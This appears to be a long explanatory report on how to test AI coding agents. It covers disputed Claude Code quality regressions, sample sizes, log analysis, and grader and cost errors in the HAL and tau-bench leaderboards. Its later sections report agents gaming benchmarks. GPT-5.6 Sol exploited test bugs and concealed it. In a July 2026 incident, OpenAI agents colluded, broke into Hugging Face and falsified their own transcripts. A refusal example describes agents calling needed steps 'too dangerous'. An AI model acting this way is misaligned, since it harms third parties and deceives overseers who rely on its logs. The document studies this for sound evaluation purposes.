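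Vanik also wrote a "stop hook", a script that sends the agent back to work if its closing message contains a phrase such as "good stopping point". The script fired 173 times in March and, according to the analysis, never before 8 March. But Vanik added each phrase after an incident and, according to the text, the script was unnecessary in the good period, so it may not have existed then. Searching the February logs for the same phrases would be a fairer comparison. The count also needs checking, since the breakdown by category adds up to 149 and the breakdown by date to 176.

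### Hidden thinking and shorter thinking

Boris Cherny of Anthropic's Claude Code team replied on the issue and reposted his answer on the forum Hacker News as bcherny. He said the disappearance of the thinking text was "a UI-only change" that did not affect the thinking or its budget. He suggested that Claude may have analysed logs that lacked the text and not realised that the thinking still took place.

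This was a reasonable objection to the March figures, but it couldn't explain the drop in late February, when the logs still contained all the thinking. To explain that drop, Cherny pointed to two changes that he said Anthropic had made in February. Only the first fits the date. On 9 February, Anthropic made adaptive thinking the default for the new Opus 4.6, so the model decided how long to think instead of having a fixed budget. The second change lowered the default effort to medium, but by his own account this happened on 3 March, after the drop.

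Cherny later found more evidence against adaptive thinking in five transcripts from a different user. All the requests had asked for high effort, but the model did no reasoning on the turns where it made things up. The turns with deep reasoning were correct. He suggested switching adaptive thinking off, but the user tried this and reported similarly poor results. *The Claude Code Nerf*, an online commentary, attributes the turns without reasoning to Laurenzo's data, but they came from this other user's transcripts.

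### Anthropic's postmortem

In late April, Anthropic published a fuller explanation, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which traced users' complaints to three changes in the product.

| Start | Change | Effect | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March | Medium default effort instead of high | Shorter waits, but complaints that the agent was less intelligent | 7 April |
| 26 March | Removal of old thinking from sessions idle for over an hour | A bug repeated the removal on every later turn, leaving the agent forgetful and repetitive | 10 April |
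| 16 April | A system prompt limit of 25 words between tool calls and usually 100 in final replies | A 3% drop on one evaluation | 20 April |

The first two changes affected Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, and the third also affected Opus 4.7. None of them affected the API, which other programs use to call the models directly, so a tester who sent prompts straight to a model would have found nothing wrong with it.

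Anthropic's own checks missed all three problems at first. Many employees used a different build from the public one. Even when staff tested public versions, an unrelated change to how thinking was displayed hid the memory bug in most command-line sessions. Anthropic's pre-release evaluations showed no drop from the length limit, and only a broader set revealed the 3% drop.

Anthropic calls the memory bug a corner case because it needed a session that had been idle for over an hour. But some users routinely return to idle sessions. Willison (2026) had 11 open when he read the postmortem and estimated that he did more of his prompting in such sessions than in new ones. A benchmark that starts every task in a fresh session and finishes it without a break would never trigger the bug.

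### What the dates rule out

InfoQ finds that the symptoms in the logs align closely with the postmortem, while noting that the postmortem doesn't verify every claim. The dates fit less well. These are the weekly figures for reads per edit, with the start of each week:

| 2 Feb | 9 Feb | 16 Feb | 23 Feb | 2 Mar | 9 Mar | 16 Mar | 23 Mar | 30 Mar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.3 | 5.2 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 1.6 |

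Most of the fall had happened by the week of 16 February, more than two weeks before the first of Anthropic's three changes. The lower default effort may have contributed to the smaller decline in March, but only in sessions that used the default. Laurenzo told Cherny that her team had been running at maximum effort for some time, according to *The Claude Code Nerf*. The logs end on 1 April, before the length limit arrived.

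The memory bug overlaps with only the last week of the logs. Reads per edit didn't clearly change that week, but user interruptions rose from 5.9 to 11.4 per 1,000 tool calls in the period from 24 March, as one would expect if the agent kept forgetting what it was doing. This rise is probably the best match between the two accounts.

The postmortem confirms that Claude Code got worse for many users in March and April, but it doesn't explain the February change in Vanik's logs. Adaptive thinking could still be the cause, and so could the change of model. Opus 4.6 came out in February, so the first days of the baseline must come from an older model. Claude Code's logs normally record the model's name, but the published analysis doesn't separate the results by model.

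### More agents and more projects

The user's work changed as well. According to Vanik's text, he ran one to three sessions at a time on two parts of a software project in February, then between five and more than ten sessions across ten projects in early March. The published percentages imply about 1,160 edits in the two-week baseline, or 83 a day, compared with about 930 a day in mid-March.

A change in workload could lower the number of reads per edit even if the product stayed the same. An agent reads a lot when it explores an unfamiliar part of a project and mostly edits when it carries out an agreed plan. Delegation could lower the number too. About 26% of Vanik's requests in March came from subagents, which did research and code review for the main agent. If one agent reads a file and another edits it, a script that checks each agent's history separately will count an edit without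 a read.

The timing doesn't fit this explanation well, because the ratio fell in mid-February and the text dates the expansion to early March. But daily edits had already risen more than sevenfold on average between 13 February and 7 March, and the published figures don't show when in that period the rise began. Comparing the same kind of job in the same project before and after would be a better test, and Vanik could have done some of this comparison with his logs.

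The analysis also estimates that poor quality multiplied the number of requests by 10 to 15, on top of the growth in sessions. This estimate relies on a count of 1,498 requests for all of February. That count is almost certainly incomplete, because the tool-call percentages imply roughly 16,000 tool calls in the two weeks to 12 February alone.

Vanik's logs therefore show that the agent behaved differently in his sessions. They are weaker evidence about whether its code got worse, because nobody scored the code with hidden tests, and they can't show why Anthropic made any change. *The Claude Code Nerf* argues that Anthropic was saving money, since Vanik's usage in March would have cost $42,121 at API prices and his subscription cost $400. That motive is plausible, but API prices aren't Anthropic's costs. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledged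 lowering the default effort but denied that a shortage of computing power was the reason.

Another argument for rationing in the analysis is that the length of thinking began to vary more with the time of day. The longest median signature for any hour of the day was 2.6 times the shortest before Anthropic hid the thinking and 8.8 times afterwards. However, the longest later median comes from an hour with only 13 blocks, and the next longest from an hour with 50. Without those two hours, the later ratio is also 2.6.

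### Public trackers and false alarms

Several websites run benchmarks repeatedly to catch changes like these. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* describes one that gives Claude Code the same 50 programming tasks every day. It tests the product, not just the model. *The Claude Code Nerf* reports that the tracker still rated Claude Code as normal when Laurenzo filed her issue.

Even if the agent does not change, its daily score will vary by chance. If the runs are independent and the agent succeeds in about half of them, a day's score from 50 runs will fall within about 14 percentage points of the agent's average 95% of the time, and a week's score from 350 runs within about five. The length limit lasted four days, or about 200 runs, which gives a margin of about seven points. If Anthropic's 3% means three percentage points, the tracker had little chance of detecting the effect.

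Small samples can also produce false alarms. In April 2026, BridgeMind, which runs the BridgeBench coding benchmark, announced that Anthropic had degraded Opus 4.6, citing a fall in accuracy from 83.3% to 68.3% within a week. *Viral BridgeBench Post Claims Claude Opus 4.6 Was ‘Nerfed’* (Okoth, 2026) reports computer scientist Paul Calcraft's objection that the first score came from six tasks and the second from 30. On the six tasks in both tests, he put the scores at 87.6% and 85.4%, and attributed most of the difference to one invented answer. Okoth doesn't explain why 87.6% differs from the 83.3% that BridgeMind published.

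When Okoth's article appeared on 13 April, Anthropic had already ended the first two of its three changes and hadn't yet made the third. A bad test can look convincing when the product has a real problem, even if the test didn't detect that problem.

Suspicions continued with later models. The Japanese post *Claude Opus 4.8がnerfされた可能性の検証v2* describes periods from mid-June 2026 when Opus 4.8 seemed to get worse in Claude Code and then recovered. The post found too little evidence that Anthropic had secretly swapped the model. It lists other things that can change while the model name stays the same, including the server software, the effort setting, how Claude Code shortens long conversations, and the rules for falling back to another model.

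AI Stupid Level (2026), another tracker, uses the Page-Hinkley test. The test keeps a running total of how far scores fall below their past average and raises an alarm when the total passes a set limit. This can catch a small decline that persists for weeks, which comparing scores from two days would miss. As of 2 December 2026, after about 70 days, the tracker had found no sustained decline in Claude Fable 5.1 on its coding, reasoning or tool-use tests, though it could have missed a short fault.

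### The same tasks for every release

A planned test avoids the problem with Vanik's logs by giving every version the same work. The tester keeps a set of tasks with fixed starting files and hidden tests, restores the files before each run, and repeats the whole set whenever the vendor releases a new version.

Fullscript built a set like this from its own engineering work. The agent sees the problem, the allowed context and the repository's usual instructions, but not the reference solution or the hidden tests. Before a task enters the set, its hidden test must fail on the original code, because a test that already passes can't show that the agent fixed anything. Some tasks represent ordinary work. Others contain a trap that a plausible solution could miss, and Fullscript expects models to differ mostly on these.

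For every run, the tester should record the product version, the model named in the replies, the effort and thinking settings, the permission mode, the rules file and the time. A proxy transcript adds the exact system prompt. A vendor's changelog, such as the dated one Anthropic (2026) publishes for Claude Code, helps but can't replace these records. According to *The Claude Code Nerf*, the changes that Cherny described didn't appear in any release notes, although Anthropic did announce the lower effort in a message inside the product. The tester should also back up the logs. Vanik had lost his January logs, which contained much of the work he considered normal.

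Running the old and new versions on the same day helps locate a change. If only the new version does worse than before, the cause is probably in the program on the user's machine. If both do worse, the cause is more likely on the server. The comparison isn't conclusive, because the server can treat the two versions differently. Ben Sghaier and colleagues avoided that problem by running the model on their own server, which a tester can't do with a closed model.

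The tasks should also resemble how people use the product. Some should involve long sessions, and at least one should resume a session after it has been idle for over an hour. Later models may have trained on the old tasks, so the tester can add a few new ones each time, but must run them on both versions and report their results separately. BridgeMind mistakenly compared averages from two different task sets.

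Besides the pass rate, a tester can calculate reads per edit on the fixed tasks. Because the tasks stay the same, a change in workload can't explain a fall in this ratio. Every run includes many tool calls, so the ratio may reveal a change in behaviour before the pass rate does, but the tester still needs the hidden tests to find out whether the change did any harm.

### How many runs a comparison takes

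Suppose the old version succeeds in 80% of runs and the new one in 70%. The tester wants at most a 5% risk of reporting a difference when there is none, and an 80% chance of detecting this one. If p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, the number of independent runs needed for each version is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The value 1.96 comes from the 5% limit in a two-sided test, which can detect a change in either direction, and 0.84 comes from the 80% chance of detection. The bracket measures how much results vary by chance, here 0.16 + 0.21 = 0.37. This gives n = 7.85 × 0.37 / 0.01, or about 290 runs per version and 580 in total.

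The difference between the rates is squared, so halving the drop that the tester wants to detect requires almost four times as many runs:

| Fall in success rate | Runs per version |
|---|---|
| 80% to 60% | about 80 |
| 80% to 70% | about 290 |
| 80% to 75% | about 1,090 |
| 80% to 77% | about 2,940 |

Testing both versions on the same tasks can reduce these numbers, because the tester can compare the results task by task. For example, if 14% of tasks succeed only with the old version and 4% only with the new one, the success rate falls by ten points and about 140 tasks are enough. Running 50 tasks six times each gives 300 results, but they mainly show how the agent does on those 50 tasks, and its performance on other work may not have changed in the same way.

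Few testers can afford this for every release of a product like Claude Code, which went from version 2.1.101 to 2.1.116 in ten days that April. A cheaper plan is to run a small set of tests on each release and save the expensive tasks for versions that look different. The small set could be scripted scenarios like Parikh's, which cost roughly 32 dollars for 290 runs. The tester should compare each version with an old baseline as well as with the previous release, because several small declines can add up even when each is too small to notice.

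Frequent testing also produces false alarms, on average in one of every 20 comparisons between versions that perform equally well. The tester should therefore repeat any surprising comparison with new runs and leave the original results out of the second calculation.

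## When does a test score mislead?

Even a pass rate measured precisely over many runs doesn't show how the agent passed. Two agents can fix the same bug and pass the same hidden tests, one by finding the cause in the code and the other by copying the official fix from the project's saved history. They get the same score, but only the first has shown that it can fix a bug nobody has fixed yet. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) report in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that agents on SWE-bench have found fixes in the saved history, because the test environment gave them access to later versions of the project.

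### From a score to a decision

Someone who chooses an agent by its benchmark score assumes that the score reflects the agent's ability, that this ability will be useful in real work, and that the agent will work safely. Kirgis and colleagues collected counterexamples to each assumption.

A score can overstate or understate ability. In one cybersecurity benchmark, agents found the exact answers in online write-ups. On HCAST, a set of software tasks, a scoring bug led testers to underestimate Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16%. On CORE-Bench, where agents reproduce the results of scientific papers, the grader accepted too narrow a range of numbers and understated Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by 17%. Another team raised an agent's cybersecurity score by 10% just by installing missing Python packages.

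Even an accurate score may not predict how useful an agent will be, because the test conditions can differ from the user's. In one set of cybersecurity tests, agents kept improving as their token budget rose to 50 million, so a test with a smaller budget would understate what they could do for a user who allows more tokens. Scores also don't reflect differences in safety, since an agent that fails because of a small syntax error gets the same zero as one that fails by deleting a whole branch of the project.

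Kirgis and colleagues argue that testers need to read run logs to catch such problems. How an agent succeeds matters because people use benchmarks to predict how it will do on new work, where there is no existing fix to copy. Kirgis and colleagues also consider the objection that a success counts however the agent achieved it. This has some force, since a user with a broken program may not care where the fix came from.

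### How to read thousands of logs

Kirgis and colleagues recommend that testers decide which of the three inferences is in doubt, make sure the logs contain the information needed to answer the question, compare any automatic labels with human ones, and check how the labels relate to success and failure.

How much evidence a tester needs depends on the claim. A single deleted database proves that an agent can do serious damage, but measuring how often agents take shortcuts requires a method that misses few cases and raises few false alarms. To show that cheating inflated a score, the tester also needs to check whether the runs with cheating passed, because cheating in a failed run can't have inflated the score.

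*Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) turns similar advice into a procedure. The tester sets a purpose, collects the logs in a searchable database, reads some of them, narrows the question to observable signs, builds a scanner that checks for those signs automatically, validates the scanner, and uses the results.

Their worked example began with unexpectedly low scores on Cybench, a set of 40 security challenges. In some of the failed runs, the agent had called a necessary step "too dangerous" or stopped halfway. A search for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry" found a few refusals but missed others that were worded differently. The team therefore had a language model read each complete log and choose one of four labels, ranging from an earnest attempt to a persistent refusal. The model needed the complete log because an agent can refuse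 at first and do the work later. In early trials, the model sometimes continued the security challenge instead of labelling the log, so the team made its instructions clearer.

Reading logs at random is a reasonable start, but some logs are more likely to reveal a fault in the test. Dubois and colleagues suggest looking at successes that took suspiciously few steps, runs that stopped near a token limit, and easy tasks that an agent failed after solving harder ones.

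### Checking the model that reads

When a model reads the logs, the tester also has to test the model. The usual method is to compare its labels with human labels on a sample. Precision P is the share of flagged logs that really show the behaviour, and recall R is the share of real cases that the model flags. Testers often combine them as

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

In the refusal example, the F1 score of 0.998 on 400 logs is less impressive than it looks. One researcher supplied all the human labels, which may be acceptable for something as recognisable as a refusal. The paper names GPT-5 as the reader but gives the score for Sonnet 4, so it is unclear which model the team validated. The team also changed the definition of an indirect refusal after looking at the results, then tested the new definition on the same logs. Because the team had fitted the definition to those logs, the second comparison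 was likely to look good. Kirgis and colleagues recommend testing a definition on logs that weren't used to write it.

Dubois and colleagues also recommend including logs that the scanner did not flag in the validation sample, because otherwise nobody can tell how many cases it missed. They say human raters should label the logs before seeing the scanner's answers. The reader model should quote the passage that supports its label, since models sometimes report things that a log doesn't contain. They also advise validating the whole scanner again after switching to another reader model.

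### Faults in half of the airline tasks

Kirgis and colleagues applied their principles to the airline part of τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark with 50 tasks. A language model plays the customer. The agent looks up and changes reservations in a database, and has to follow the airline's written policy. The grader compares the resulting database with the one a reference solution produces. Many coding benchmarks also judge a long run only by its end result.

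The study measured consistency with pass^5, the probability that an agent succeeds in all of five attempts at a task, averaged over the tasks. If task i has nᵢ runs and cᵢ successes, and there are T tasks, the general estimate for k attempts is

pass^k = (1/T) Σ C(cᵢ, k) / C(nᵢ, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. An agent that succeeds in eight of ten runs has a pass rate of 80% on that task. But only C(8, 5) = 56 of the C(10, 5) = 252 possible sets of five runs contain no failure, so its pass^5 is 22%.

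Kirgis and colleagues looked for tasks that almost every agent failed, or that stronger models failed relatively often. Either pattern can mean the answer key is wrong. Two language models then judged whether the failed runs should have passed, and people checked every task.

Of the 50 tasks, 25 had faults. In nine, the reference solution broke the airline's policy. Eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database, tools or grading, such as an upgrade tool that changed the price but not the cabin. Across 13 models, the faulty tasks lowered the average pass^5 from 40.0% on the 25 sound tasks to 20.8% on all 50.

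The two averages imply a pass^5 of about 1.6% on the faulty tasks. The score was bound to rise somewhat, because the search started with tasks that agents failed. A search for faults that let agents pass undeservedly might have lowered it. Still, the faults are specific enough for others to check, and a separate team at Amazon flagged 24 tasks, including 20 of the same tasks.

The models were much less reliable here than in the refusal example. GPT-5 flagged 35 tasks as faulty, and people agreed on 23 of them, for a precision of 66% and a recall of 92%. If the researchers had relied on GPT-5 alone, they would have thrown out 12 sound tasks and kept two faulty ones.

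Even after the tasks were corrected, the score was not a good guide to usefulness. Kirgis and colleagues examined 13 of the sound tasks in which the customer pushes for an exception to the policy. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had roughly the same pass^5, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in and break the policy. That difference would matter to an airline with persistent customers.

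### Shortcuts in HAL's logs

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, looked for such problems on a larger scale. Their leaderboard, HAL, uses the same evaluation software for many agents and benchmarks. They ran agents 21,730 times, using nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web browsing, science and customer service, for about $40,000. They published all the logs and used a language model to search some of them for shortcuts and failures.

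Some agents avoided the work the benchmarks were supposed to measure. On CORE-Bench Hard, an agent should run a paper's code and report the results. When DeepSeek V3 couldn't get a script to run, it wrote invented values into a file. An agent running o4-mini guessed the results from general knowledge. On SciCode, a set of scientific programming problems, some agents wrote fixed values into their programs to pass the tests.

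In eight cases on AssistantBench, a set of web-research tasks, an agent found the benchmark's answer online. Kapoor and colleagues describe three of these cases, and in two the agent carried on without using the answer. Kirgis and colleagues later wrote that such agents copied the answers, which can't be true of all of them. A log that shows an agent opening an answer file, as some of AgentSpy's recordings did, is therefore strong evidence of access but not of copying.

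Some low scores may also understate the agents' abilities. On AssistantBench, SciCode and CORE-Bench, the agent ran into an obstacle such as a crashed browser or missing software in 40% to 56% of failed tasks. These figures don't show how many failures the obstacles caused, because the agent might still have failed without them.

The logs also exposed a fault that would have inflated scores. The official τ-bench code included an agent that received worked examples before each task, and some of those examples came from the test itself. Kapoor and colleagues had already spent about $1,000 on runs with this agent when they noticed, and they withdrew the results.

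The number of shortcuts could be higher or lower than the researchers report. They checked flagged logs by hand for three questions and found that 87% to 100% of the flags were correct. But those questions covered following instructions and verifying answers, not shortcuts, and the researchers did not measure how many cases the log reader missed.

Most of HAL's scores also come from single runs, so some of the differences behind its best-known result, that more reasoning often doesn't help, could be chance. The paper's abstract states that higher reasoning effort reduced accuracy in most comparisons. The results section makes a weaker claim, that accuracy was equal or lower in 21 of 36 comparisons.

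### A grader that missed half the runs

HAL published its files, so an outsider could check its grading. In *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, Liu (2026) recalculated some of HAL's results from those files without running any agents. Liu is the paper's only author, but other people can repeat the calculations. Liu also co-wrote *What Does a Harness Buy?*, a comparison of coding harnesses.

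HAL ran the airline tasks in two main harnesses. Tool-Calling was written for the benchmark, while Generalist also handles other kinds of work. Across nine models, Generalist scored 13 percentage points lower than Tool-Calling on the 41 tasks whose reference solution uses the database. A reader could easily conclude that a general-purpose harness makes an agent worse at a specialised job.

The gap came from how conversations ended. τ-bench's grader runs only if the agent transfers the customer to a human or the simulated customer signals that the conversation is over. Generalist often finished by sending one closing message without transferring the customer, and the simulated customer usually didn't send the signal in reply. In those cases, the grader never compared the databases, and HAL stored a score of zero. The grader ran in 98% of Tool-Calling's runs but only 51% of Generalist's.

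Liu replayed the agent's actions from the ungraded runs and applied the benchmark's own rule. Generalist's accuracy on the 41 tasks rose from 0.30 to 0.43 across its ten models. On the nine models that both harnesses ran, the two had been 13 points apart and were now tied.

| Model | Tool-Calling, all graded | Generalist, published | Generalist, all graded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 49% | 52% | 60% |
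| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 37% | 50% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 31% | 10% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 38% | 17% | 37% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 22% | 20% | 32% |
| GPT-4.1 | 29% | 20% | 27% |
| GPT-5 | 44% | 34% | 43% |
| o3 | 49% | 20% | 38% |
| o4-mini | 41% | 18% | 38% |

Generalist still trails with seven of the nine models, mostly by a few points. It leads with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and those leads offset the deficits in the pooled result. Each model has only 40 to 82 Generalist runs, too few to show whether such small gaps are real.

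The regraded scores also somewhat overstate the agents' performance. Most of the increase comes from tasks where the correct solution only reads the database. τ-bench passes any run that leaves the data unchanged on these tasks, so an agent could pass by doing nothing. On tasks that require a change to the database, Generalist's score rose only from 0.28 to 0.33. Those gains are more convincing because the agent made the required change in each of the 23 runs that newly passed. Liu also kept the benchmark's answer key, including the faulty tasks that Kirgis and colleagues identified. The tie therefore shows that the two harnesses score about equally under τ-bench's rules, but not that they serve customers equally well.

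The correction also doesn't settle whether general harnesses do worse at coding. Kapoor and colleagues also compared Generalist with a specialised harness, which won 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard and 11 of 12 on a set of 50 SWE-bench tasks. Liu's finding doesn't affect these results, because τ-bench's rule about endings doesn't apply to those benchmarks.

### Doubled costs and the grader's actions

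HAL reports cost as well as accuracy, and Liu found that many of its reported costs were double what they should have been. The logging software can record one model call twice, once when the agent's software makes the request and once when the request goes to the model's provider. Both records contain the same token count, and HAL added up all the records, so it counted the tokens from these calls twice.

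The leaderboard gives a cost of $149.98 for Tool-Calling with Claude Opus 4.1 at high reasoning effort, but the calls cost $74.99. Either price is believable for 50 airline tasks, so a reader has no reason to suspect an error. The error also distorts comparisons between agents, because it inflates some costs and not others. Liu found an exact doubling in 70 of 134 runs of whole benchmarks and no duplication in 46. Kapoor and colleagues had removed the duplicate records before analysing the logs, but not before calculating the costs.

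The published logs contained another error that could mislead anyone using them to check a score. To grade a run, τ-bench replays the correct actions in the same environment the agent used. The environment adds every action to one list, and HAL stored this list as the agent's actions. Liu found the grader's actions in 68% of 2,334 public airline records. In 58 of them, the agent had made no tool calls, but the record showed the complete correct sequence of actions.

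Deleting the end of each record doesn't solve this, because the grader's actions sometimes appear in the middle. Liu overlooked this in his first analysis, in September 2026, and misclassified 73 graded Generalist runs as ungraded. He later corrected the figures.

### Grading old runs again

Benchmark developers sometimes fix their graders, and regrading saved runs seems an easy way to keep old scores comparable. Liu tried this with different versions of the grader for τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench.

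An announced correction to the banking tasks turned some failures into passes, so it could only raise scores, but it still moved Gemini 3 Flash from ninth place to a tie for fifth among 17 entries. The grading criteria also changed for 14 of the 50 airline tasks, and the list of changes did not include a warning that old and new scores were no longer comparable. Regrading 800 old airline runs changed 77 results, some from pass to fail and others from fail to pass. One model lost seven points, and two others swapped places in the ranking.

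The most serious error affected the telecom tasks. In one version of the test, the agent works alone and uses the customer's tools itself. The regrading command identifies this version by the agent's name, but four files used a slightly different name, so the command rebuilt the environment without the customer's tools. Every replayed call to those tools failed, but the command printed warnings and still produced a final score. The scores for the four files fell by 59 to 82 points, in one case from 0.99 to 0.17.

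A correct fix can change a ranking, and a faulty regrade can make it look as if the agent's ability has dropped sharply. Someone comparing an agent's scores from February and July needs to know whether the same grader produced both.

### The response and the proposed checks

Liu reported the three HAL errors on 3 September 2026. By his account, HAL's maintainers confirmed all three on their own archive within five weeks and added leaderboard warnings that some costs are too high, that Generalist's airline scores are a lower bound, and that users should remove the reference actions from the logs. As of 3 November, the archived numbers were unchanged, the maintainers of τ-bench and τ²-bench had not replied to his reports, and an outside contributor's fix for the telecom error was still waiting for approval.

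The maintainers' reply is good evidence that the HAL errors were real. Liu examined only two leaderboards, so his findings don't show how common such errors are elsewhere. He argues that other leaderboards probably have similar faults, because many benchmarks start grading only when a run ends in a certain way, and every new harness can end it differently. That expectation is reasonable but untested.

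Most of the checks he proposes are cheap:

- Publish the share of runs that reached the grader. "Accuracy 0.30, graded 51%" would have warned readers not to trust the comparison.
- Count each model call once, and publish the ratio between the sum of all records and the sum without duplicates. A ratio of exactly two is an obvious sign of double counting.
- Label every action in a log with its source: the agent, the simulated user or the grader.
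- Name the version of the grader and of the tasks. After a regrade, list the results that changed, and stop if too many replayed actions fail.
- Put a list of known errors in the downloadable archive, because someone who already has the files may never see a warning on the website.

A private tester can use the same checks. The first would be especially useful for coding agents, because a harness could crash or exit before submitting its work, and the results file might show only a failure.

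### One model and three time horizons

Even when the software works correctly, the tester has to decide what counts as success. In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks and detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested in the same simple harness. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, the agent exploited bugs in the test environment, extracted hidden solutions and then tried to conceal this.

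METR tests an agent on more than 100 tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, then estimates the agent's "50% time horizon", the task length at which it succeeds half the time. An agent with a two-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that takes a person two hours. The horizon doesn't measure how long the agent itself can keep working.

The estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depends almost entirely on how METR scores the cheating:

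| Treatment of runs with detected cheating | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, although all three use the same runs. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR normally counts cheating as failure. That rule suits a user who wants honest solutions, but it can understate the model's ability, because the model may have cheated on tasks it could have solved properly. Counting the same runs as successes credits the agent with tasks it may not have been able to solve.

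Discarding the runs removed data from several of the longest tasks, which are the most informative for a strong model. R&D World reports that the confidence interval for the 71-hour estimate is 13 to 11,400 hours. The upper end is more than five years of full-time work. METR does not consider any of the three values a robust measurement.

Any run in which METR missed cheating counts as a success under all three rules, so even the 11.3 hours could be too high. A news report that gives only one of the three numbers leaves out the rule that produced it. For a model like this, the rate of detected cheating may be more useful to a customer than any of the time horizons.

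### Passing code that maintainers would reject

An agent can pass the tests without cheating and still produce code that the people who maintain a software project wouldn't accept. Hidden tests usually check only whether the program behaves correctly, but maintainers also expect readable code, documentation and new tests.

An earlier METR study examined this with 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, attempted each task without seeing the original programmer's tests. On average, it passed those tests in 38% of runs, with a margin of error of 19 percentage points. METR staff reviewed 15 of its solutions by hand and judged that none was ready to merge into the project's main code.

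Only four of the 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and three had formatting or similar problems. One also lacked some required functionality, which the hidden tests had failed to detect. The reviewers estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make a passing solution acceptable. The original programmers had averaged 1.3 hours per task, so the agent's work could still have saved time, though METR calls its repair-time estimates very rough.

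Zero acceptable solutions out of four is weak evidence about how often passing code is good enough. It is compatible with a true rate of up to 53%, by the calculation used earlier for boundary tests. The reviewers also weren't the projects' maintainers, and both projects have unusually high standards. The same code might be acceptable without changes in a small internal tool.

Kirgis and colleagues cite a later METR study from March 2026, which found that maintainers would not merge about half of the SWE-bench solutions that pass the tests. This is consistent with the earlier result, given the tiny sample. If the same share applied to an agent that passes 70% of the tasks, it would produce solutions that are ready to merge for about 35% of the tasks. The share could easily differ for newer models, because developers can also train them to write better documentation and tests.

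To interpret such figures, we also need to know how often maintainers would reject human-written solutions that pass the same tests. Reviewers can disagree about style, and some might judge code more harshly if they know an agent wrote it. A good test would mix human and agent solutions, hide who wrote each one, and ask maintainers which they would accept and how long the rest would take to fix.

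## What are outside testers able and allowed to see?

Outside testers can ask maintainers to judge an agent's code without the vendor's help, but they need that help to read a model's hidden reasoning. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI supplied the model's raw reasoning through a special interface, along with a "railfree" version of the model and a guide to setting up the Codex harness. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published results.

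### Five levels of access

| Access | A question it can answer | A question it can't answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary account | How often does the agent solve these tasks? | Why did its results get worse last week? |
| Source code | What does the harness do after five identical tool calls? | What instructions does the vendor's server add? |
| The user's own logs and recordings | Did the agent run the tests before reporting that they passed? | What was the model's reasoning, if the log leaves it out? |
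| Special interface | Does the hidden reasoning mention cheating on these tasks? | Did training reward cheating? |
| Vendor's internal records | What did agents do in an incident inside the company? | What will the agent do in a customer's project next month? |

Outside testers can access hidden reasoning, server logs and unreleased models only if the vendor cooperates. Vanik ran into this limit when Claude Code stopped saving the model's reasoning in his logs.

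Testers with access to internal records still need to run ordinary tests. For example, OpenAI's training records might not show which files Codex opens on a customer's laptop, but a recording of system calls from a single run would.

Investigating a serious incident requires the most access. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff, and search the training data for similar behaviour. For a deeper study, they would also retrain models without parts of that data to see whether the behaviour disappears.

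### METR and the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI then let three outside researchers study how the agents had behaved. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their six days of work at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of people losing control of AI.

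OpenAI had planned a two-day visit but invited the researchers back twice, and the data improved each time. At first they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the break-in, so the sample couldn't show how many agents stayed out of the attack. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used a shared message board. The two sets overlapped and contained about 1,300 transcripts in all.

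The transcripts included the models' raw reasoning. OpenAI also supplied the contents of the message board and free use of GPT-5.6 Sol, worth roughly $400,000, to analyse the material. The researchers interviewed nine OpenAI employees. To check whether the transcripts were complete, they picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that sent each one. They concluded that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

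About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. They had already worked out the expected answers but wrongly believed that the scoring program would check how they had found those answers. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about this program. They recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway, often to help the other agents.

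The agents also looked for ways to falsify their own transcripts, and about 7% of the transcripts contained at least one false entry. An entry could show one command when a different one had run. The researchers found only small experiments that were easy to spot, but they can't rule out better-hidden cases. Anyone who relies on run logs should therefore ask whether the agent could have altered them. A separate recording of system calls helps only if the agent can't access the recorder.

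### What the investigation left out

Wijk and colleagues agreed with OpenAI to answer seven questions, such as which models took part, how they reasoned and whether they tried to conceal their actions. They could not investigate how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a broader pattern, or how well OpenAI's safeguards and response had worked. They also could not run the unreleased research model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI told them it had blocked its own researchers from using the model too.

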